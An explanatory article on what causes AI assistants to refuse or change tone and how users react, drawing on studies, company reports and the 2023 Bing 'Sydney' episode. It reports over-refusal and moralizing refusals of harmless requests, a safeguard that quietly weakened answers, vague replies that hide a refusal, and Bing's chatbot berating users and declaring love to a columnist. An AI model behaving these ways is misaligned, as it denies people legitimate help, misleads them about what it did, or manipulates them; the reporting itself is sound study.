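# How Users Interpret AI Refusals and Safety Behaviour

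## What produces a refusal or a change of tone

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude refuse some requests. The companies want to keep their products from helping with weapons, fraud or self-harm, but those subjects are hard to separate from ordinary ones. A refusal is any response in which the assistant does not do what the user asked, whether or not the assistant says so. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Partial compliance falls between answering and refusing, with the assistant giving general information but leaving out the details that could do harm.

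Users see the assistant's answer but have to guess the reason for it. *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a complaint on OpenAI's community forum, was posted by a user who had chosen the older model GPT-4o but kept getting replies labelled as GPT-5's, with a different tone and less intensity. The user suspected either a wrong label or "an undisclosed substitution of the model". Other users call the assistant censored, lobotomized (robbed of its personality or intelligence by restrictions), or nerfed (a gaming term for deliberately weakened). Each word implies a particular cause, and there are at least nine possible causes.

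The model itself is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The company can change the instructions and programs around the model without changing the weights.

| Cause | What the user sees | How fast the company can change it | Does it alter the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | A refusal, a warning or a vaguer answer | Slowly, through new training and tests | Yes |
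| System prompt | A new tone or length in every chat | Within days | No |
| Injected reminder | Sudden caution partway through a chat | Within days | No |
| Classifier | A blocked reply, a banner or a switch of model | Within days | No |
| Router | Single replies in a different manner | Within days; it acts on each message | No, another model answers |
| Replacement of the model | A different character in every chat | Overnight, once the new model is ready | A different model takes over |
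| Published policy | Nothing, until another layer follows it | The text at once, the behaviour later | Only through later training |
| Fault in serving | Poor or garbled answers for some users | Days or weeks, to find and repair it | No |
| Random variation | Different answers to the same question | It is always there | No |

Suppose a novelist asks an assistant which common medicine could kill a character in her book, and how long it would take. She means no harm, but someone in danger could have typed the same words.

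### What training puts into the model

Safety training teaches a model which requests to decline and how to handle sensitive ones. Anthropic's account of how Claude deals with talk of suicide says that this training uses feedback from real people about how Claude should act, along with data the company generates from its own idea of Claude's character. Reinforcement learning then rewards appropriate answers. OpenAI also uses written rules. Its reasoning models, which produce working text before they answer, learn from examples in which that text refers to a policy on the subject. The final training examples leave the policy out of the prompt, so the model has to apply it from memory. Refusals that result from such training are written in fluent prose and don't cite a rule number.

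For years OpenAI trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, showed that the wording of a request could determine which response a model gave. The researchers asked o3, a reasoning model, the same question in two wordings. It concerned the electrical set-up for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, which could be used for a fireworks display or a bomb. o3 gave the whole calculation when the question read like an engineering exercise, but only a one-line apology when it opened with a plain request to be told how to light the charge.

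OpenAI's answer was a method it calls safe completions, which it built into GPT-5 in August 2025. The training now turns on what the reply contains, and much less on what the user seems to intend. The model learns three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and offers alternatives. Each practice answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

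*r* = *h* × *s*

Invented scores for the novelist's question illustrate the effect. A full answer with the drug and dose might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare apology might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1. A reply that describes the hospital scene but leaves out the drug and dose might score 0.6 and 1, giving a reward of 0.6, so training favours this reply. OpenAI also changed the test in the underlying policy from whether the user sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing to whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm.

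Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a small model that differed only in safety training, one trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the replies to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's replies. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's reply more helpful in 30%. This is decent evidence that people prefer a partial answer to a flat refusal, but the reviewers were judging replies to other people's prompts and had not had their own requests refused.

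The method raised helpfulness on average, but it also made some answers more restrictive. GPT-5 declined to give the numbers that o3 had given for the engineering version of the fireworks question, and instead offered safety standards, manufacturers' data sheets and a circuit template with no values. A licensed pyrotechnician who moved from o3 to GPT-5 would have met a new restriction. Users can easily miss partial compliance because a vaguer answer may not contain any words of refusal.

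Training changes slowly, but a company can retrain a model and keep its name. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes how OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 without changing its name, then withdrew the update because the answers had become too flattering. Users who said that GPT-4o had changed that month were right.

The trained boundary can also differ between users. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, lets the company make refusals more conservative for users it has flagged as a potential high risk. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, sets out stricter limits on self-harm, eating disorders and several other subjects for users the company knows or predicts are under 18. Two novelists could therefore send the same sentence to the same model and get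 different replies because software misjudged the age of one of them.

OpenAI reports that Astra refuses harmless requests less often than its predecessors and adds fewer judgemental caveats. Anthropic wrote harmless single messages about suicide and self-harm to test Claude Opus 4.5, which refused 0.075% of them, or about one in 1,300. These figures are low, and they come from the companies themselves. Anthropic also ran its tests without Claude's system prompt, and OpenAI ran its own without the safeguards that surround the model in use. The figures therefore describe the trained models alone, whereas users encounter them with these additions.

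### Instructions the user does not see

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company gives the model before a conversation begins. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude app, which include guidance on sensitive conversations. Adding a line to the system prompt can make the model more guarded in every later chat, without retraining.

An assistant's behaviour can change within days when its developer edits its instructions, as happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to curb wordiness, and on 20 April it removed it because code quality had suffered. The instruction asked for final answers of at most 100 words unless the task needed more, The Decoder reported. Wider tests later showed a 3 percent drop in quality.

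An injected reminder is an instruction that the company's software adds to an ongoing conversation. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes a similar feature in ChatGPT called the "safety summary". A separate model writes a short factual note about something worrying in an earlier chat. ChatGPT keeps the note for a limited time and uses it when a later request raises a serious safety concern. If the novelist had written about her own low mood some days earlier, such a note could accompany her question about medicines, and ChatGPT would then refer her to a helpline instead of answering as it once did.

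That may be the right response, since the two messages together do look worse than either alone. But it depends on the note being accurate, and in more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI's notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI also found that users of everyday chats had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes. The notes should matter least in everyday chats, so this result doesn't show how people fare when a note is wrong about them.

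### Classifiers and routers

A classifier is a separate program that scores a message or a reply for risk. OpenAI describes its defences against the misuse of Astra for hacking as layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and detection after the fact. The company decides what happens after a high score. On Claude's website, a classifier for suicide and self-harm, which also picks up fictional scenes, triggers a banner with crisis resources. The novelist could get a good answer from the model and, next to it, a banner meant for someone in crisis.

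Other classifiers stop the reply. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, covers the current Claude models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. When a classifier blocks a request before the model produces any output, the developer's program receives an ordinary response that contains no text but gives the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work can trigger both of these categories, as well as "frontier_llm", which covers the development of competing models, and a catch-all category for general harms.

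According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the app usually reruns a blocked request on a less capable model, shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with that model until the user switches back. With Opus 5.5, this can happen to toxicology questions that could serve good or bad ends, while everyday health questions go through. The novelist's question falls between the two. The classifiers also check whatever the model reads, including files, web search results and memory from earlier chats, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch.

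A company can change when its system refuses or changes tone without changing the main model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in 2026, its system card described a safeguard that would "limit effectiveness" on requests about building frontier language models without telling the user, as the programmer Simon Willison noted amid a public outcry. That June, the company told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly go to another model "starting this week". A user who had run into the original safeguard would have seen a weaker answer and no refusal, and would have been right to suspect a secret downgrade.

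A router decides which of several models answers a message. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a safety router in ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by Willison (2025) that sensitive or emotional messages might be sent to a different model. He said the switch was temporary and made message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The following month OpenAI (2025) wrote that the sensitive parts of conversations went to reasoning models or to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that paying users accused the company of secretly switching them to inferior models. Under such a router, the novelist's question about the overdose could go to one model and her next question, about chapter titles, to another. The tone would then change twice in three messages without any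 change to either model.

### Replacement, policy, faults and chance

When a company replaces a model, everything about the assistant can change in one day, from its warmth to the requests it declines. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, by Wu's count, when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. GPT-4o's weights had not changed, but users no longer reached them by default.

A change in published policy affects answers less directly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The April 2025 version listed categories of instruction that call for "refusal or extra caution" (OpenAI, 2025). The October version changed this to "refusal or safe completion" (OpenAI, 2025), which matches the method GPT-5 already used. Editing such a document doesn't change any answers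 by itself. The novelist would notice a difference only after OpenAI trained a model on the revised rule or wrote it into a model's instructions.

Some changes are unintentional. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One sent requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration. It affected 0.8% of those requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Later requests from an affected user tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people repeatedly got worse answers while others noticed nothing and said so online. A second bug inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Anthropic says that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, which outsiders cannot check. A fault of this kind is more likely to garble the novelist's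 answer than to cause a refusal, but a reply that misses the point can look like evasion.

Chance can also determine whether a model refuses. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word and picks one at random according to those probabilities. This usually changes only the wording, but a request close to the boundary of what the model was trained to refuse can be answered one day and refused the next, even if nothing else has changed.

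### The same refusal from several causes

Suppose a novelist asks an AI assistant about fatal overdoses and reads that it cannot give details. Training may have led the model to refuse questions like hers. A line in the system prompt, or a note about her earlier chat, may have made a refusal more likely. A classifier or a router may have passed the question to a more cautious model. The refusal may also have been chance, since the same model can respond differently to the same question. The wording she sees could be identical in every case.

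A user can run some tests to find out what caused a refusal or change of tone, but they help less than one would hope. If she sends the question again and gets an answer, that suggests the refusal was due to chance, but a router that acts on single messages could produce the same result. Starting a new chat removes the earlier conversation but not the system prompt, and OpenAI designed its safety summaries to carry over between chats. Asking the assistant for its reasons is a poor test. The best clue is a label naming another model, where the company shows one. Developers have more to go on because Anthropic's software gives them the stop reason and often the category, and a notice in Anthropic's app marks each switch of model.

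### Folk theories and the reading of intention

People who cannot see how a system works explain it from what they can see. Researchers call such an explanation a folk theory, and much of their work on folk theories concerns social media. In 2015, Eslami and colleagues studied Facebook's News Feed, where software chooses which posts a person sees. According to Wu's summary, they showed that users reason about the hidden mechanism from its visible results. Someone who stops seeing a friend's posts might conclude that Facebook favours other people, that the friend has hidden the posts, or that the friend has stopped posting. All three explanations fit what is on the screen. Reasoning this way is sensible when the evidence is poor, as it is for the novelist.

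Unlike a feed, a chatbot talks and says "I". This matters because when a person declines a request in the first person, they have a reason, and the listener looks for it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on research into human refusals to explain the effect of the wording. A refusal threatens the self-image that the person asking wants to maintain in front of others, and the reason given for it assigns the blame. "I am not able to" places the blame on the speaker, "the rules forbid it" on an outside authority, and "that would be wrong" on the person who asked.

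Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the 3,200 results. Most models gave mainly ethical reasons for refusing, citing the harm or impropriety of the request more than company rules. In 2% of cases a safety filter blocked the request, so there was no reply to interpret. Because the prompts were harmful, the study cannot show how often users with innocent requests are morally rebuked. But if over-refusals are worded the same way, a novelist who asks an innocent question reads a first-person judgment of her character, when the company's training actually led the model to refuse because her question resembled a dangerous one.

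This also helps to explain why users describe a change of tone as something that happened to somebody. Users who call an assistant "lobotomized" imply that it used to have a mind, and those who call it "censored" imply that it would have said more. They may be most likely to talk this way when the assistant had seemed kind. Wu summarises a study in which Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 18 users of Replika, a companion app, and found that their relationships with the chatbot grew partly because it seemed accepting and did not judge them. When a classifier produces a refusal, someone who has come to rely on that acceptance can feel that a friend has turned cold.

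## How people react to refusals in experiments and interviews

When an AI assistant refuses a request, people are annoyed both by the missing answer and by the way the assistant declines. Since 2024, researchers have tried to separate these reactions using ratings of prepared replies, votes on real replies, and interviews with people who had been relying on a chatbot when it refused them.

### Refusals set against answers

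Wester and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, ran two studies of how people perceive denied requests. One covered requests that a model is technically unable to fulfil, and the other covered requests that social policy stops it from fulfilling. Participants judged a brief baseline denial that gave no reason and three other styles, which were factual, diverting (steering the user towards something else) or opinionated. The baseline scored worst, and participants found it more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

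Chatbot Arena offers evidence on how people respond when the question is their own. Visitors to the website type a prompt, read replies from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these contests, all with a single prompt. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand to train a classifier, which sorted the whole collection and was right in 88% of test cases.

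The classifier separated ethical refusals, where the model declines for reasons of safety, law or propriety, from technical refusals, where it declines because of its own limits, such as being unable to look up today's gold price. Ordinary answers won 36% of their contests, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. When the other model gave an ordinary answer, technical refusals won 13% and ethical refusals 4%.

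The gap between the two kinds of refusal may reflect an extra penalty for refusing on moral grounds, as Pasch concludes, since both leave the visitor without an answer. But the prompts also differed, which could explain some of the gap. When one model admits that it can't know today's gold price, the other model's "ordinary" answer may well be made up, and some voters will notice and prefer the admission. A model that declines to explain how to get into a computer has no such advantage, because the other model's answer is probably what the visitor wanted.

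The same data suggest that moral disapproval is not what irritates voters most. Some replies voiced an ethical concern but did the task anyway, as when a model said that it did not encourage gambling and then supplied betting formulas. These replies won 38% of their contests, slightly more than ordinary answers did. There were only 1,235 of them, but voters seem to tolerate moralizing if the model then answers the question.

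Pasch also found that visitors punished refusals less when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as a request involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the subject of the request. Even so, a contest is a harsh setting for a refusal because visitors, unlike someone using ChatGPT at home, can see another model's answer beside it.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, avoided the problem of differing prompts by preparing several replies to the same request, all written in advance by GPT-4o. They recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant judged eight exchanges, for a total of 3,840 judgements. The requests looked harmless, and the researchers supplied a motive for each one. For example, a participant might ask for the best way to recover deleted messages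 from a phone after reading that the aim was either to rescue a relative's family photos and messages or to expose someone's private conversations.

The reply was either a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal. A direct refusal only declined, an explained refusal also gave a reason, and a redirection declined but offered related information. The fourth kind was partial compliance. Participants then filled in scales from 1 to 7. The averages below are calculated from the regression coefficients that Zheng and colleagues published.

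| Reply | Satisfaction | Would use it again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Explained refusal | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

Compared with a full answer, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and partial compliance lowered it by 1.41. Frustration rose by 2.85 points after a direct refusal and by 1.11 after partial compliance. The main finding is therefore that partial compliance cuts negative perceptions by more than half compared with direct refusal. Redirection, which most resembled the diverting style people had liked in 2024, did no better than an explanation.

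The result for partial compliance needs caution because some participants may not have realised that the chatbot was holding anything back. The researchers had told GPT-4o to write replies that appeared cooperative, stayed deliberately vague and never mentioned refusing. Participants even rated these replies as slightly more transparent than the explained refusals, at 4.4 against 4.3. A company that chose its refusal style by such ratings would end up hiding its refusals. The experiment did not test partial compliance that is open about what it omits.

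Whether the participant's assigned purpose was innocent or harmful explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings of helpfulness and practically none in the other ratings. How well the reply matched the participant's expectations mattered much more, explaining 73% of the variation in satisfaction. That figure probably overstates the importance of expectations, because participants rated the match and their satisfaction in the same short survey, and a person who is pleased with a reply tends to rate both highly.

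Users with innocent motives, the group that over-refusal affects, seem to resent a flat refusal more than users with harmful motives do. Zheng and colleagues conclude the opposite, but their coefficients, added up for each group, do not support this. Compared with a fully answered innocent request, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by about 3.9 points when the motive was innocent and about 3.3 when it was harmful. Partial compliance lowered it by 1.6 points for both groups. The published conclusion relies on one term of the statistical model and leaves out a second, a penalty for chatbots that refuse the wrong people, which also applies to every innocent request that was refused.

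Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from this. Participants were playing a role, and Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that they stayed in it. Many of the requests were also plainly harmless, such as "How do vaccines work?" and a question about the benefits of a balanced diet. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a balanced diet looks broken however it words the refusal, so some of the anger at direct refusals may be confusion.

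The participants preferred a full answer even when their assigned motive was harmful. A company therefore can't use satisfaction to decide which requests to refuse, only how to refuse them. Companies do use preferences in training, often through reward models, programs that score a model's replies to steer what it learns. Zheng and colleagues tested six reward models, which often scored partial compliance lower than any other kind of refusal. The nine language models they tested also seldom used partial compliance. All nine predate GPT-5, whose safe-completion training rewards something close to it.

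The largest recent experiment, reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), studied refusals that come from uncertainty, where the model would otherwise make something up. None of the requests were dangerous, and the refusals didn't imply that the user had done anything wrong. The experiment bears on safety refusals only indirectly, by showing how much people value getting some answer.

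In February 2026, 599 people in the United States, again recruited through Prolific, read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. For each question they saw a correct answer, a false one or a refusal. One group saw no refusals, and the other groups saw two or four, with or without a reason. A refusal without a reason was a single sentence in which the AI said it could not answer the question. When the AI gave a reason, it added that it had not found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

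Participants could tell correct answers from false ones to some extent, rating the false ones about 0.8 points lower for accuracy on a five-point scale. They were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. A bare refusal scored 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Adding a reason raised this to 1.9 among people who saw two refusals, but only to 1.4 among people who saw four, an increase small enough to be due to chance. People who saw four explained refusals read each of the two stock reasons twice, which probably made the reasons less convincing.

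Participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues also rated the definite answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate, and no more confident, than those of a system that always answered. The researchers had wondered whether refusals would make the other answers seem more reliable, as admitting ignorance now and then can do for a person. Refusals did not lower participants' overall opinion of the system either, which covered things like warmth, competence and trust. The exception was people with a strong need for cognitive closure, a psychological measure of how much someone wants definite answers and dislikes ambiguity. They rated the system that never refused 0.4 points higher than the others, and they were also worse at telling its correct answers from its false ones.

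If companies train on ratings like these, they will teach a model to guess. The finding about explanations is more useful for understanding safety refusals, but it may not carry over to them, because a reason such as "this could be used to hurt someone" could make users wonder whether the assistant thinks they would hurt someone, while "I found conflicting information" doesn't raise that concern.

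### What the wording does

Linguists who study how people use language in real situations call the self-image at stake in a refusal "face". Positive face is the wish to have that image valued, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. A refusal threatens both because it rejects what the person hoped for and blocks what they were about to do. This is why people soften refusals with apologies and excuses. Someone who says "I'd love to help, but I'm hopeless with phones" gives up a little of their own face to protect the other person's.

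Li and colleagues built a scheme for classifying chatbot refusals on this basis. It records first whether the model did the task, then the reason it gave for declining, and then any wording that softens or sharpens the refusal. The request about deleted phone messages shows what difference the reason makes. The wordings here are invented.

| Type of refusal | Example | Who gets the blame |
|---|---|---|
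| Bare | "I can't help with that." | Nobody, so the user has to guess |
| Policy-based | "My guidelines don't allow me to help with recovering messages." | The company and its rules |
| Ethics-based | "Reading someone's private messages is a violation of their trust, and I won't help with it." | The person who asked |

Suppose a user wants to recover the last messages her late mother sent her. The bare refusal gives no reason, so she may attribute it to a fault, a rule or a change in the model. The policy-based refusal gives her a policy to be angry with, rather than herself. In the ethics-based refusal, the assistant makes a false claim about her and presents the judgement as its own, which the policy-based wording avoids. The same training could produce all three refusals.

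The models declined 77% of the harmful prompts that Li and colleagues sent them. They gave an ethical reason in 70% of those refusals, gave no reason in 23%, cited policy in 6% and claimed to be unable to help in 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. GPT-5.5 was used to classify the refusals, and it matched human coders on the reason in 72 of 77 test cases.

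The models rarely softened their refusals the way people do. None hedged, and only 3% of refusals gave some explanation before the "no". The models made up for this with practical help, which is a kind of courtesy but also implies what the user should want. They offered to do something else in 55% of refusals and supplied a safer alternative in 39%.

Apologies used to be common in chatbot refusals. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, analysed how chatbots decline "unsafe" requests, using a linguistic method that tracks how a text expresses evaluation. She describes refusals that open apologetically, then raise the stakes between the speakers and regulate moral values. Li and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models and found that those from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%. Over the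 same period, OpenAI's models became more inclined to judge the request, so a user who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.3 would have noticed fewer apologies and more disapproval, at least for requests like those in the study.

Sympathetic refusals can also be judgemental. Asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues count this as a form of concern that carries a judgement, since it treats the request as a symptom. A crime writer who got such a reply would have good reason to feel insulted. The models were kindest in the suicide and self-harm category, but around 40% of refusals there still presented the request or the intention behind it as wrong. Clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude towards people who self-harm, many of whom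 already feel ashamed.

How much this matters to users is less certain than the theory suggests. Li and colleagues analysed only what models wrote and did not measure users' reactions. Pasch did measure reactions, but classified refusals as "ethical" by the model's reason for declining, so the category includes replies with no moral language. One example is just an apology and a statement that the model cannot help, which would be a bare refusal in the scheme above. The 8% win rate therefore can't be attributed to moralizing. The evidence that wording hurts comes from users' own accounts.

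### Refusals in conversations about mental health

For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who turn to chatbots for support and 21 professionals, such as therapists, psychiatrists and peer support workers, about refusals during conversations about mental health. The survey took place in August 2025, and six of the users and ten of the professionals then gave interviews.

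The survey asked professionals and users to rate the psychological effect of refusals described in news reports and on Reddit, from extremely harmful (1) to extremely helpful (7). Professionals gave an average of 4.1 and users 3.6, on either side of the midpoint of 4. Ratings varied much more within each group than between the two, and the samples are small, so the difference is weak evidence that the groups disagree. Both groups together expected the long-term effects to be better (4.1) than the short-term ones (3.5).

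In the interviews, people usually began their accounts of a refusal well before it happened. One man had read newspaper articles about people who talk to chatbot characters, and had heard from friends about their wonderful conversations with ChatGPT. He came to regard it as a friend, and was angry and sad when it declined to discuss something, because he thought friends were supposed to talk about anything. Another user thought of the chatbot as a tool and knew that it had refused to help in an online quarrel because of safety rules, but still felt "kind of betrayed".

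Users also objected to what the refusal implied about them. A man who remarked that alcohol made him more tired than when he was young was told that the chatbot could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor, though he had not asked for advice. He began to wonder who might use what he had said, since the chatbot no longer seemed to be on his side. A woman who was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer was told that the system could not break curses for her, which she had not wanted. She attributed this to Western assumptions about religion. Both replies were over-refusals in the strict sense, and crude word matching could have produced them, but the users explained them with theories about surveillance and cultural bias.

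One woman, who has a disability and uses chatbots partly to save her energy for the people in her life, said that the first refusals she received made her feel ashamed. She still came to prefer open refusals to gentle ones. She called a soft refusal "camouflaged" when it changed the subject in the middle of a friendly reply. It left her unsure what had happened and spoiled the voice she relied on, whereas an open refusal at least showed her that something she had written had set off the system. Her preference conflicts with the ratings that Zheng and colleagues collected, where the vague reply did best among the refusals. Perhaps soft refusals please people until they learn to recognise them, which someone who talks to a chatbot every day will do but a participant who sees one partial answer won't.

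She also praised a line from Replika, the companion app, in which the chatbot apologises that it is still learning to talk about a topic. The chatbot takes the blame, as a polite person would, which happens in almost none of the refusals that Li and colleagues studied. But the excuse may be false. If the company has decided that its chatbot must avoid the topic, the apology spares the user's feelings by misinforming them about the cause.

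Many refusals in these conversations end by recommending professional help. Users' reactions to this advice depended mainly on whether they could get that help. The man who had lost his temper with ChatGPT lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, and he later decided that it had been right to tell him to seek help. The woman with the disability avoided 988, the American crisis line, because she feared for her privacy and had heard of police turning up to check on callers. She thought suggestions to take a walk outside were ableist. The man who had mentioned alcohol said he already knew about doctors and had a telephone.

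The professionals mostly supported such referrals, but they disagreed about how much else a chatbot should do. One argued that nobody can predict how a distressed person will take a chatbot's words, so the safest course, under the principle of doing no harm, is to hand over to a human. Another thought that only someone in the same room can judge a person's mood. A third accepted that people will use chatbots whatever professionals think, and wanted chatbots to act as a first line of help and work out what kind of help each person needs. The handover itself was also a concern, and one professional said that a crisis number given on its own could make people feel as if the AI were "hanging up on them".

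She also discussed a chatbot that had refused to tell somebody where to find methamphetamine, which she found understandable on the surface. In her own practice, she would ask what the person hoped to get from it, and she imagined a tenant whose landlord would accept the drug as rent. Another professional described how clinicians grade suicide risk by asking about plan, intent and means, raising their level of concern with each answer. Both approaches require continuing the conversation at the point where a refusal tends to end it. Users similarly suggested that a chatbot ask what they meant before assuming the worst, though they accepted that some people would lie to it.

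The professionals' views on attachment were hard to reconcile. One thought it dangerous that a single system might serve as romantic partner, doctor and financial adviser without the boundaries her profession had developed over decades, partly in response to abuse by its own members. Another proposed using the attachment. People don't like to let down someone they are close to, so a chatbot could give a user phone numbers to call and later ask which ones they had tried. This might well get more people to call, but it would also deepen the dependence that worried her colleague.

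What happens after a refusal also matters. A therapist who has to report that a client is in danger may lose the client's trust, which one professional told the researchers happens a lot. The therapist can try to win it back the following week, but the chatbots did nothing comparable. One user reasoned that the chatbot was just a machine trying to be safe, and still felt that nobody could help. The woman with the question about prayer switched to Google's Gemini, which ended any protection ChatGPT's refusal had offered.

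Tang and colleagues conclude that one cannot judge a refusal by its message alone. They divide the experience into five phases: forming expectations, triggering the refusal, reading its wording, receiving a referral and coping afterwards. A company shapes users' expectations long before any safety rule applies, by training the model to be warm and saying little about its limits. The same refusal therefore ends what one person considers a service and another considers a friendship. Several participants wanted the chatbot to explain at the start what it would and would not do, as therapists tell new clients when they must break confidentiality. This seems the most practical of the proposals, since the chatbot wouldn't have to infer what each user is thinking.

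The accounts are vivid but come from a narrow sample. Only 13 of the 32 users surveyed had themselves been refused when seeking support. The researchers took their scenarios from places where people go to complain, all the participants lived in the United States, and those who volunteered probably had more to say about refusals than most people. Tang and colleagues make no claim about how common these experiences are. They also left out romantic and sexual roleplay, a repeated source of conflict between companion apps and their users.

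### What these studies cannot show

Most participants in the experiments had no personal stake in the answers. Both Zheng and colleagues and Nahar and colleagues paid people to read prepared replies to questions they had not thought up. These participants may react more calmly to a refusal than users who urgently need an answer, but they may also mark a reply down for flaws that a busy person would overlook. Visitors to Chatbot Arena type their own prompts, but they see a second reply alongside the first, and many come to test the models.

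Hardly any of this work covers more than one exchange on a subject. In ordinary use, a user who is refused often rephrases the question, explains herself, argues or gives up, and the assistant may relent. Participants in the experiment with 18 questions could do none of this, and half finished within 17 minutes. Their opinion of the system stayed steady after four refusals, but the experiment doesn't show how four refusals a week would affect it over a year.

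The claim that ethical wording in refusals drives users away is plausible but unproven. Researchers have carefully counted how often models give ethical reasons, and users in interviews have described shame. But neither of the two large experiments compared reactions to the same refusal given with a moral reason, a company rule and no reason at all. Zheng and colleagues treated all explanations as one category, and the explanations in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues concerned missing or conflicting information. The missing comparison would be inexpensive to run.

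Satisfaction scores also don't measure how well a refusal protects people. The man who was furious with ChatGPT but later thought it had done the right thing would have given it the lowest score at the time. A company that trained on that score would have made the next refusal weaker.

Finally, the experiments recorded how people felt about a refusal but not what they thought had caused it. The system stayed the same throughout each session, so participants could not compare today's assistant with last month's. People who complain that a company has "lobotomized" their chatbot are making that comparison, usually from memory.

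## "Lobotomized": Bing Chat and Replika in 2023

In February 2023, users said companies had "lobotomized" the companion app Replika and Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft had just built into its search engine. A lobotomy is a now-abandoned operation that severed connections in the front of the brain and often left patients placid and dull.

### Bing Chat and "Sydney"

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023, and some soon posted conversations in which it argued with them. Fortune (2023) described one in which Bing refused to believe a user and listed what the user could do next, beginning with "Admit that you were wrong, and apologize for your behavior." *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, its name was really Sydney. It also declared its love for him, and *Bing Unbound*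 quotes it as writing "You're married, but you love me."

On 15 February, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone its designers had not intended. The company explained that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

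Both problems follow from how the product worked. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), Bing's software sent the model the user's message, the recent conversation, search results and a system prompt, called the metaprompt, for every reply. The conversation is only a few lines long at the second question, but by the twentieth, an increasingly emotional exchange may make up much of the model's input, and a program that continues text will tend to continue in the same tone. A user who asks about the chatbot's secret wishes and responds to each answer with fascination therefore helps shape the character.

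On 17 February Microsoft limited testers to 50 exchanges a day and five per conversation. After the fifth, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic and cleared the earlier text. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* reported that this would affect few people, since the vast majority found their answers within five exchanges and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But some of the people who talked for longer had come for the conversation itself. Two days earlier, Microsoft had written that testers were using the chat for "social entertainment", which it had not fully foreseen.

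Bing also stopped discussing itself. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* listed this alongside the two limits, but Microsoft's announcement did not mention it. When Bloomberg reporter Davey Alba asked whether she could call the chatbot Sydney, it replied "I'm sorry, but I have nothing to tell you about Sydney" and ended the conversation. It gave similarly curt replies to questions about its feelings, according to Gizmodo's *Sydney, We Barely Knew You*. Someone who had read its earlier statements about wanting to be free could easily read these replies as those of a person ordered to keep quiet.

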